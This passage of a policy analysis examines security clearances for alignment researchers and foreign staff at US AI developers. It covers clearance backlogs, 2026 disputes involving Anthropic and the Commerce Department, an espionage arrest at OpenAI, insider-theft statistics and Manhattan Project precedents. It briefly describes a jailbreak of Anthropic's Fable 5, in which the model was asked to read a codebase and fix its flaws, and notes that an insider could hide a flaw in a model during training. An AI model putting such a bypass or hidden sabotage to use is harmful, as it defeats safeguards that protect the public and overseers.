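If the program sponsored 1,000 people for Top Secret clearances at once, they would add less than 1 percent to the 152,000 pending cases. One thousand is about four times the estimated number of US citizens who do alignment research in the United States, so it leaves room for engineers and support staff. DCSA handled about 142,000 initial Top Secret investigations in the year to March 2026, or roughly 390 a day, so 1,000 more would be about two and a half days of work.

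A program that classified everything would have to clear far more people. The four developers in Olson's comparison employ more than 11,000. If all of them were citizens and applied in the same week, investigators would have about four extra weeks of work at the Top Secret level. Other applicants would notice the delay, but the system could handle the extra work.

These calculations assume that alignment researchers are average cases, but many aren't. Most have close foreign colleagues, and foreign influence was the most common single cause of the longest delays at intelligence agencies in fiscal 2017. Many also live around San Francisco, where a small number of investigators might have to interview thousands of neighbors and coworkers. But a program with the president's support could probably get its cases moved to the front of the queue.

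The larger loss is the time each person spends waiting. If the roughly 250 citizens in the field all waited 243 days, they would together lose about 166 years of work on the classified models. The loss would continue after the first group arrived, because a safety team of 100 that replaced 20 people a year would always have about 13 replacements waiting for a decision.

Something similar has already happened at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. In September, it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance as it tried to rebuild its staff after the previous year's cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

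### Eight months of AI progress

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the longest task a model can handle would double twice in 243 days. If the best model could do a 20-hour job when a researcher applied, the best model when she got her clearance could do an 80-hour job, and she would start work on a different kind of system from the one she had prepared for. If an interim clearance took 24 days, the tasks would lengthen by only about 15 percent.

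The comparison doesn't directly measure danger. A model that can do jobs four times as long isn't necessarily four times as hard to align, and a program might not need four times the safety staff. The doubling rate is also a past trend that could slow, and it was reported by a company that sells the models. Researchers also don't forget their skills while they wait, especially if they can study open-weight models or keep working for their old employer.

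The comparison does show that the order of vetting and classification matters a great deal. If the government classified the models on the day it started vetting staff, most of its safety researchers would miss about two doublings, but they would miss none if it sponsored them eight months earlier. The industrial rule makes early sponsorship difficult, because it requires companies to keep clearance requests to the minimum they need and bars them from building up "a cache of cleared employees". A program could instead classify only the weights at first and then classify test results as clearances came through, or it could draw on a reserve of experts whom the government had cleared in advance.

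## How foreign staff at US AI developers were treated in 2026

No American developer's research was a state secret in 2026, so foreign employees could work on unreleased models without a clearance, but their access still became a security question. The Pentagon cited Anthropic's foreign workforce in court in March, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June, and the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer employed by OpenAI in October. These episodes give some idea of how officials would treat foreign staff if the government took control of the models.

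### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's workforce

The first episode began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the department exclude a supplier from its sensitive computer systems.

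On March 17 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a federal court in a written declaration that Anthropic's foreign workforce, including Chinese nationals, added to the risk. The department had already acted by then. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum Michael had written on March 2. Its conclusion gave four reasons why the risk had grown, none of which concerned the nationality of Anthropic's staff: the company's contract terms, its supposed demand for a say in military operations, its statements to the press, and its questions about one military use of Claude.

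Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied that company staff had gone through the government's clearance vetting. He added that, as far as he knew, no other AI company had used cleared staff to build models for classified networks. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which DCSA had granted after 18 months of vetting. That is more than twice the 243 days that a contractor's employee waits on average for a Top Secret clearance, so a developer without a facility clearance could wait longer for its own approval than for its researchers'.

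Ramasamy's reply addresses only part of Michael's concern. Nearly everyone who holds a clearance is a US citizen, so the vetting doesn't cover the foreign researchers who work on Anthropic's commercial models. One of them could still steal trade secrets, or tamper with a model in training before it reached the government. The court found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before it is deployed. Those tests might miss a flaw hidden by a skilled insider, but that is true of every developer's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

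Just Security notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories have all recruited heavily from abroad, so a foreign workforce can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The judge wrote that by August the government relied on only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust".

Anthropic has won one case over the designation and lost the first round of another. On August 27 the California court ruled that the designation under one procurement law was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech and denied it due process. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 supply chain law, by two votes to one. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had argued that Congress wrote that law to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors, but the majority decided that motive didn't matter. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit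 Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges held that a company "manipulates" its product under the law when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

The majority's main reasons concerned how Anthropic trains Claude, not who trains it, but one of them could apply to any developer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A future administration could make a similar argument about a company whose training team includes Chinese nationals.

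On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If the Pentagon ran a classified AI program, it would probably be reluctant to hire Anthropic as a contractor. The company's American safety researchers are eligible for clearances as citizens, but they would then need another sponsor.

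### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the government sent AI companies two conflicting messages within a week. The president's national security memorandum of June 5 offered willing companies help with vetting their staff. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to release Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Mythos 5 has powerful cyberattack abilities, and Fable 5 is a version of it with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public.

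Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening. Everyone could still use its older models.

According to the statement, the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This is Anthropic's account of evidence it had received only verbally. If a jailbreak was the concern, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because Americans could use the same method.

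The department partly relaxed the order in late June and lifted it on June 30, after about two weeks of negotiation. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on July 1 (Willison (2026) reproduces its notice in full). Just Security stresses that the settlement covered only these two models, so the department could send a similar letter about any developer's next model.

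No published account seems to describe what Anthropic's safety teams lost in those 18 days, but the scale can be roughly estimated. With the middle share of citizens estimated earlier, a safety team of 100 people would include 55 US citizens. If the other 45 were split between green cards and temporary visas in the same ratio as foreign-born science and engineering graduates in general, about 25 would have green cards and 20 would have visas. Export law would have exempted the green-card holders, so the order would have cut off about 20 people. The number on visas is probably higher in a field as young as alignment research.

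Anthropic's statement refers to "any foreign national", a term that normally includes green-card holders. If the company cut off every non-citizen that Friday evening, 45 people on the same team would have lost access. Just Security uses the narrower legal term "foreign persons", and the published sources do not show which group the company excluded.

The affected researchers could still study older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. This would have helped interpretability researchers somewhat, since they can develop a technique on one model and later try it on another. It would have helped much less with testing whether Mythos 5 itself behaves deceptively. American staff could apparently keep working on both models inside the company.

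The order also affected people outside Anthropic. Before releasing Fable 5, the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testing groups, which together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. The government's complaint was about those safeguards, but the letter barred the institute's foreign staff from using the model to check them without a license. An American classified program that excluded foreigners would lose the same testers for much longer than 18 days.

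Reactions in the industry were mostly hostile. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, a Fortune report (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". He couldn't see why an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would keep Britons away from American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

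Ball also speculated that people who fear AI could destroy humanity, perhaps including some of Anthropic's own staff, might welcome the order because it could slow development. From a safety point of view, it was a poor way to do that, because it stopped foreign researchers from studying two of the most capable models while leaving the company's American staff free to build the next ones.

### The recorder in an OpenAI conference room

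On September 30, a specialist team searching an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco for surveillance equipment found a hidden audio recorder. It was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's statement of October 13. The company says the device used advanced encryption and could pass on its recordings discreetly. OpenAI used its own AI models to examine the device and trace it to an employee, then went to the FBI, which arrested him.

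The Justice Department identified him as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Mint reports that he is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Prosecutors allege that he researched how to build a recorder and where to put it. They say searches of his home and electronic devices turned up similar components and photographs that appeared to show him scouting other areas, including a second room that OpenAI used for sensitive meetings. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI fired him on the day of his arrest and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

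An order like the one in June would not have affected Alfozan, because he had a green card. A ban on Chinese nationals would not have affected him either. Saudi Arabia is an American partner, and few proposals to exclude foreign staff are aimed at its citizens. But a clearance rule would have kept him out of any job that required access to classified information.

Even in a classified program, he might still have been allowed in the building. If only the model's weights were classified, a product engineer might not need a clearance and could walk past the same conference rooms every day. The rules for rooms where people discuss SCI would probably have mattered more. OpenAI found the device by searching the room, which any program could do regardless of its citizenship rules.

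### Proposals to exclude more people

The June letter alarmed developers partly because some officials had already considered a broader ban. According to Just Security, The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of June 2. No public text of the proposal seems to exist, so it isn't clear whether it would have covered green-card holders. Including them would have raised the safety team's losses from about 20 of its 100 people to about 45.

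After the OpenAI arrest, people outside government also called for tighter rules. Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for democratic oversight of AI. According to Mint, she told Fox News Digital that foreign nationals at AI companies could threaten national security even if they never stole a model, because they could learn what a company was working on and who its partners were. Officials who accepted this argument would have to restrict staff who never handle model weights, such as evaluators and oversight teams. The argument also applies to American staff, who hear the same conversations.

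The Energy Department faces the same question about Chinese citizens at its 17 national laboratories. In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban them from the laboratories. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the department can't properly vet so many applicants. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work at the laboratories in fiscal 2024, according to a wire story in The Tribune based on reporting by The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly critical of the Chinese government. A House investigation counted about 2,000 Chinese citizens working there by 2025, and more than 4,000 scientific papers written jointly with Chinese institutions.

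"Clearance" in this story almost certainly means permission to enter a site and do unclassified work, not a security clearance. Much of the laboratories' work is open science, and foreign scientists have long taken part in it. The figure of 3,200 leaves out permanent residents of Chinese origin, so the number of people with Chinese citizenship is probably higher.

The senators connected their request to the Genesis Mission, the department's AI effort, and a ban could affect safety research there. Banning Chinese citizens throughout the national laboratories would prevent a program based at one from hiring them even for unclassified work on theory and open-weight models. A foreign theorist without access to the weights poses a much smaller risk than one with access, although she could still pick up useful information from colleagues.

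### Evidence on insider theft

People who want to exclude foreign staff can point to real thefts. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Prosecutors alleged in the US Department of Justice's 2024 announcement of his indictment, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, that he had secretly been working for two companies based in China. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the department announced charges against three engineers in San Jose, who allegedly took secrets from Google and other companies and moved confidential data to unauthorized locations, including Iran.

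Citizenship was a poor guide to who posed a risk in an earlier case that also involved Saudi Arabia. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing users' personal information to Saudi officials. According to MIT Technology Review's *Two former Twitter employees have been charged with spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019), one of them, a Saudi engineer named Ali Alzabarah, allegedly collected information on more than 6,000 users. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen who allegedly received at least $300,000. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah was believed to have left for Saudi Arabia before the charges.

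The table shows which of these people each kind of rule would have excluded. It also includes Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who sold secrets to Moscow for years.

| Insider | Status | Excluded by an export-law ban on foreign persons? | Excluded by the citizenship rule for clearances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google (convicted) | Chinese citizen | Yes, unless he had a green card | Yes |
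| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (charged) | Saudi citizen with a green card | No | Yes |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter (charged) | Saudi citizen | Yes, unless he had a green card | Yes |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter (convicted) | US citizen | No | No |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA (convicted) | US citizen with a clearance | No | No |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI (convicted) | US citizen with a clearance | No | No |

Six cases chosen because they are well known can't show how common insider theft is in any group. The Ames and Hanssen cases show that a clearance won't necessarily stop a determined insider. Ames passed two polygraph tests while working for Moscow. But these two cases don't show that citizens are more dangerous than foreigners, because nearly everyone the government gives secrets to is a citizen.

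Larger studies have a similar problem. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig's study for the Defense Department, covers Americans who had spied since 1947. Those who had started since 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign ties, but 65 percent were still American-born. Because the study covers Americans, its figures reveal little about foreign employees, but they are relevant to naturalized citizens like Lin, the hypothetical researcher with parents in Chengdu.

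*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors more immigration, lists 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60 percent of them were foreign-born. Nowrasteh estimated that a foreign-born resident had about a 1 in 1.2 million chance each year of committing such a crime and being identified, about eleven times the chance for someone born in the United States (1 in 13.1 million).

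This is the best statistical support for the security case, and it comes from an institution with no wish to find it. But it doesn't measure the effect of a citizenship rule, because foreign-born people include naturalized Americans, who can hold clearances. The figures also count only people investigators caught, and investigators may look harder at immigrants from rival countries.

The risk per person is also tiny. At Nowrasteh's rate, the roughly 210 non-citizens who may be doing alignment research in the United States would produce about one identified spy every 6,000 years. The true rate for people with access to frontier models must be much higher, because foreign intelligence services have far more reason to recruit them than the average immigrant, but nobody has published a rate for AI companies. Since one theft of the weights could give away the whole model, even a small difference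 in risk between two groups of staff might justify treating them differently.

### Chinese law and pressure on relatives

Advocates of a ban on Chinese nationals put particular weight on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, with no exception for citizens who live abroad. An agent could therefore present a request to a Chinese researcher in San Francisco as a legal duty that an employer's vetting would not remove.

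A researcher who becomes an American citizen, as Lin did, escapes the legal duty, but her relatives in China don't, and Beijing can still threaten them. This pressure is probably the more serious danger, and the adjudicative guideline on foreign influence addresses it, while the citizenship rule doesn't. Officials could in principle apply the guideline to a green-card holder too, although they would have to accept that she still has the legal duty.

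The law also does not show how often China makes such requests or how many people obey them. The senators argue that nobody can tell in advance who will obey, so the only reliable safeguard is to exclude everyone. That makes sense for the few jobs with direct access to the weights, where a single mistake could be disastrous, but it is harder to defend for 3,200 people in laboratories that mostly do open science.

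### Where excluded researchers would go

Excluding people also creates a security risk, because they take their knowledge with them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned after the June order that it would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China, Kahn reports. Just Security calls China the main alternative destination for top researchers and notes that Beijing recruits them through programs such as Qiming, including people with no ties to the country.

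Marcus gave no data for his prediction. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 100 Chinese-educated researchers, ten had left for China after six years in which no rule kept them from frontier models. A ban would presumably raise that number, but nobody has measured by how much, and the 18 days in June were too few to tell.

The best-known historical example is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on secret American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government took away his clearance over alleged Communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years. After he left for China in 1955, he led the development of its missiles. He had applied for American citizenship shortly before he lost his clearance, so it is at least as likely that he would have stayed if he had kept it as that his later career proved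 the government's suspicions right.

Alignment researchers excluded from the American program may be more likely to go to an allied country than to China. If the field does draw heavily on Britain, Canada and Australia, many would go to London to work at Google DeepMind or the AI Security Institute. Their knowledge would then stay with allies, and the harm to security would be small. But the American program would still lose them, and they could help it from abroad only through published research or under an agreement between governments.

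## Admitting people whom the citizenship rule excludes

The United States has run a secret crash program with foreign scientists before. The Manhattan Project relied on recent refugees, some of them legally enemy aliens, and on a team that Britain sent. Today's rules also allow exceptions for noncitizens, but they are narrow, and agencies rarely publish how often they use these exceptions.

### How the Manhattan Project used foreign scientists

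A law of June 1940 allowed a contractor to give a non-citizen access to secret work if the head of the government department concerned consented in writing. Admission therefore depended on one official's judgment, and several of the project's leading scientists benefited.

Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist, reached New York in January 1939. Army intelligence investigated him in 1940 and advised against employing him on secret work. The government also kept foreign-born scientists off its uranium committee, so Fermi could run experiments but couldn't join the group that decided what to do about the results. When the United States went to war with Italy in December 1941, he became an enemy alien and needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago. The government lifted that status for Italians in October 1942, and on December 2 he started the first nuclear reactor. He became an American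 citizen in July 1944.

Hans Bethe, a German physicist, came to the United States in 1935 and became a citizen in March 1941. He received a clearance that December, about nine months later, which is close to today's average of 243 days for a contractor's employee. He later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

Bethe and Fermi seem to have had no help with naturalization. Each had lived in the country for more than five years when he became a citizen, as the ordinary rule required. Fermi could contribute before then only because officials let him work without citizenship. A citizenship rule would also have excluded Emilio Segrè, another Italian, who was not yet a citizen when he began leading a group at Los Alamos in 1943. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in one of the two planned bomb designs, and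 the laboratory had to reorganize around a different design.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, decided some hard cases himself. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer over his security officers' objections, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer was American-born, and the officers objected to his Communist associations, not his nationality. Groves also wanted to intern the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, but the secretary of war refused.

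The British team came under the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943. Its first members arrived that December, and about two dozen eventually worked at Los Alamos. The Americans expected them to be British subjects, but many of Britain's best nuclear physicists were refugees too. Britain made Otto Frisch, an Austrian, a citizen in about a week. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, refused to give up his nationality, but Groves admitted him anyway. Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb.

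### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist, fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him in 1940 as an enemy alien, released him, and hired him for their atomic bomb project in 1941. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year. Britain made him a citizen in 1942.

MI5, the British security service, had reports that Klaus Fuchs was a Communist, including one from the German consulate in Bristol. Its officers disagreed about how much the reports mattered, and the bomb project badly needed mathematicians, so they let him stay. When he went to the United States in December 1943, the Americans relied on British assurances. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and by the following summer he had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Britain didn't catch him until 1950. Historians commonly estimate that he saved the Soviet program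 a year or two.

More records would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, because the British already had the relevant facts and misjudged them, and the Americans never assessed them. By late 1943 he had spent ten years in Britain or in British custody, which would have satisfied the ten-year condition that American officials now apply to limited access authorizations (LAAs), the narrow permissions for non-citizens with rare skills.

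A rule that admitted only Americans would have excluded Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who also gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb, or David Greenglass, an American-born Army machinist who passed on sketches. It would also have kept Fermi off the project until he became a citizen in the summer of 1944.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The wartime record shows that a government in a hurry can admit foreigners within weeks if a senior official has the authority and is willing to take the blame. But that authority can be temporary. In 1954 Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the standards then in force.

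Stolen model weights would help a rival much faster than bomb secrets did. After Fuchs gave the Soviets the bomb design, they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and they tested their first bomb four years later. A rival with enough computing power could run a stolen model the same day. An official who made an exception like the one Groves made for Rotblat would therefore be taking a bigger risk, at least for jobs that involve the weights.

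The refugees also had unusually strong reasons to want Germany beaten. Many were Jewish or had Jewish families, and most had lost their jobs or countries to fascism. Some Chinese researchers in the United States dislike their government, but many came for a degree or a salary and have parents at home whom Beijing could threaten. Russians who left after the invasion of Ukraine may be a closer parallel to the refugees. Canadian and British researchers are a different case because their governments are allies.

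An AI program would struggle to impose the conditions that Los Alamos did. Managers there censored the mail, restricted travel and kept families behind a fence. The scientists had few better-paid alternatives, and the younger ones might have been drafted. An alignment researcher who disliked such conditions could join a company in London, probably for a higher salary.

The general citizenship requirement for access to ordinary classified information comes from an executive order, so a president could relax it with another order, even in peacetime.

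### Limited access authorizations

According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, an employer seeking a limited access authorization (LAA) under the industrial security rule must obtain either a written decision that the material may be disclosed or an export license from the State Department before it applies. The official in charge of the contract must endorse the application form, and the employer must submit an approved technology control plan before the government will grant the authorization.

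The researcher fills in the clearance questionnaire only after DCSA approves the application, and investigators then examine her as thoroughly as they would for a Top Secret clearance. She may need separate forms for countries where she has lived in the past ten years. If her case took the average time for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, she would wait about eight months on top of the time the paperwork took. She couldn't start early, because the Defense Department bans interim access while an LAA is pending, according to a security checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026).

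The employer has to describe the material precisely. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearances for Non-U.S. Citizens*, the employer's letter must include the contract number, the specific items the researcher would see, and a statement that the government has approved their release to her country. Looking at any other material counts as a security breach. These limits would suit a researcher with a fixed task, such as running one interpretability method on one model, but would be a poor fit for an investigation. Someone who found a suspicious pattern in a model's internal states might have to stop and ask for a new authorization before checking the training data for its cause.

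No agency seems to publish how many people hold LAAs. The release condition and the requirement that no suitable American be available both keep the number down. Suppose a quarter of the roughly 210 non-citizens who may be doing alignment research in the United States, or about 50 people, come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the countries with which Washington shares intelligence most freely. If the program marked its weights Secret, agreed to share them with those four countries, and could show for one in three of these researchers that no suitable American was available, about 15 would qualify, though every step in that calculation is a guess. None would qualify if the program marked the weights Top Secret.

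### Exceptions for compartmented intelligence

If officials put the weights in a compartment as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), LAAs for contractors would not help, but the director of national intelligence could make exceptions to the citizenship rule. Each exception requires a letter of compelling need, but the intelligence directive on SCI access does not cap access at Secret or set a yearly limit.

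This is the nearest modern equivalent to Groves's power to admit Rotblat. It also depends on whether the director is willing to sign. If a foreign researcher admitted this way later sold the weights, the letter would show which official had let her in. Each exception would also have to follow the general rule that non-citizens see only what their own country may see, unless an agency head waived that rule.

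The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) doesn't appear to publish how many citizenship exceptions it grants or how long they take. A safety team might reasonably hope to get a few exceptions for people whose absence would stop a line of research.

### Becoming a citizen faster

Becoming a citizen removes the bar altogether. During the usual five-year wait, a green-card holder must be physically in the country at least half of the time, and she must live for three months in the state or immigration district where she applies.

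In 1985, Congress created a quicker path to citizenship for people who have helped American intelligence or national security. Under section 316(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality*, the intelligence director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service must agree that the applicant "has made an extraordinary contribution." The law still uses the 1985 titles, but later reorganizations have changed who fills two of the roles. An approved applicant needs only one year of continuous residence before becoming a citizen. The section also sets aside the usual bar on recent members of communist parties, which could matter for some Chinese researchers. It excludes people who have persecuted others, committed serious crimes or endangered American security.

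The section allows at most five people to be naturalized in a fiscal year. The U.S. Code's *Requirements of naturalization*, with amendments through Public Law 119-99, lists no change to the cap since Congress set it. At that rate, naturalizing 210 alignment researchers would take 42 years, even if they took every place. The intelligence agencies presumably want some of the places for defectors and foreign agents. The director must also notify the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses before each application, so nobody could use the section on a large scale without those committees knowing.

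Two smaller obstacles would narrow this route further. The applicant must be "otherwise eligible for naturalization", which seems to mean that she must already have a green card, so a researcher on a work visa would need to get one first. She must also have already made her contribution, so a foreigner shut out of the program's classified work would have to qualify through unclassified research, or through work she did before the government classified it.

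The CIA Act of 1949 also lets the CIA director, the attorney general and the immigration service admit up to 100 people a year, including close relatives, as permanent residents in the interest of national security. Admission wouldn't make them eligible for a clearance, but it would start the five-year wait for citizenship.

The largest recent program to offer citizenship in exchange for skills was the Pentagon's MAVNI, which began recruiting non-citizens with medical training or scarce languages in 2009. Wartime naturalization rules allowed recruits to become citizens within months, and about 10,000 people joined. In 2016 the department imposed much heavier vetting because it feared infiltration, and it stopped taking new recruits. Thousands of people already in the process waited for investigations, some for years. An AI program that promised quick citizenship in exchange for safety work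 could face similar delays, because officials would still need to investigate each person before giving them access to secrets.

Ordinary naturalization would probably supply more researchers than either special route. If the 210 non-citizens hold green cards and temporary visas in the same proportions as foreign-born science graduates in general, about 115 have green cards. If those 115 are spread evenly over the five-year wait for citizenship, about 23 become eligible each year. Not all would apply, because China and India withdraw citizenship from people who naturalize elsewhere. Those who became citizens would then have to wait for a clearance.

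An employer could increase the number of its staff who become citizens by sponsoring green cards now. Moving staff abroad could reduce that number, since an absence of a year or more normally breaks the continuous residence required for citizenship. A green-card holder who spent a classified program's first eighteen months working in London might have to restart much of her wait, unless her job fell under one of the law's exemptions, such as work for the US government.

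### Clearances from allied governments

Allied governments can vet their own citizens, and the United States can share secrets with those governments under security agreements. The allied government assures American officials that it has vetted the researcher, who then doesn't need an American clearance. The Quebec Agreement worked this way, and so does the 1958 agreement under which Britain and the United States share nuclear weapons information.

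Congress would probably have to copy the nuclear law to create a special category of AI secrets, so the 1958 agreement with Britain is the closest model for sharing them. But Congress can also end such sharing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nuclear sharing with Britain soon after British scientists had helped build the bomb, and full cooperation took twelve years to return. A British safety team that depended on American weights could lose access to them if Congress passed a similar law.

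British vetting rules would apply to the team members, although Washington might insist, as it did in 1943, on British nationality for the most sensitive work. By McAleese's count, organizations based in Britain had about 143 full-time technical safety researchers, including 50 at the AI Security Institute. An agreement with London could cover at most those 143, and vetting officers would exclude some of them for not having lived in Britain long enough.

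Private groups would find the route harder. An American contractor would need an export authorization before negotiating a classified testing contract with a British company. It would also need to have the company's facility clearance checked through government channels and, according to DCSA, would have to repeat the check every year. A small evaluation nonprofit would probably need a larger partner.

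DCSA's rules also bar an American contractor from sending a foreign employee abroad to work on a program that involves classified information. The Canadian interpretability researcher in San Francisco therefore couldn't keep her job by transferring to her company's London office. She would have to join a British team that had its own access.

A narrower provision lets citizens of NATO countries see NATO secrets. It would cover safety testing that the alliance commissioned, but not the model weights of an American program.

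How quickly foreign scientists can be admitted depends on diplomacy. In 1943 the first British scientists arrived less than four months after the leaders signed an agreement, but their governments had already spent a year arguing about the terms.

### Keeping some of the work unclassified

A program can also admit foreigners by classifying less of its research. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, from 1985, made it federal policy to keep basic research unrestricted wherever possible, and to use classification when security requires a restriction. Universities still cite the directive when they resist other controls on foreign students, and officials who wanted to keep alignment theory open could cite it too.

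The number of people this would help depends on how much the classification guide makes secret. In the hypothetical safety staff of 100, 55 jobs need no clearance if only the model's weights are secret, and 15 need none if its outputs and abilities are secret too. At the same rates, the roughly 460 alignment researchers in the United States would have about 250 unclassified jobs in the first case and about 70 in the second. The 250 jobs would be enough for all 210 non-citizens, and the 70 would be enough for a third of them.

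People don't swap jobs that easily, however. If non-citizens are distributed across the field in the same proportions as everyone else, about 95 of the 210 now do interpretability or alignment training, and even a narrow guide would cut them off from the program's weights. They would have to switch to another kind of work or continue their current work on open-weight models. Citizens who now do evaluation or oversight would have to replace them.

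Dividing the work could recover some of the contributions lost to the citizenship rule. A foreign researcher could write an interpretability tool and test it on an open-weight model, and a cleared colleague could run it on the classified one and report whether it worked. Much software development for secret systems already works this way. But the researcher would get only the results that officials agreed to release, and debugging is slow for someone who can't see the error.

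Unclassified work can sometimes be done in the same building as classified work. DCSA's guidance describes a request to admit foreigners who need to enter a cleared area but won't see classified information. An approved request would let a foreign theorist work near her cleared colleagues, though she might overhear something classified.

### Graded vetting inside the companies

The routes above all try to fit foreigners into a system designed for citizens. An alternative is to leave the models in private hands and vet everyone according to what they could damage. Just Security proposes this as a way to satisfy export law. It could replace classification only if the government were willing to leave the weights unclassified.

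Under the proposal, a developer would screen its staff according to their access. It would check most employees' immigration status and search for their names on government lists of restricted people. For staff who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, it would review contacts with certain countries, including travel and business ties. The few who could move the raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and the government's adjudicative guidelines.

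The Canadian would belong to that last group because she works on the weights. Her employer would review her finances, foreign contacts and loyalties, and could then let her keep working on them. An American colleague in the same job would go through the same review, which a plain export-control rule wouldn't require. Reviewing both of them answers the objection that export control ignores American insiders.

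Vetting would be one part of a technology control plan. In such a plan, the Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Nobody seems to have counted the foreign employees who work under these plans in other industries.

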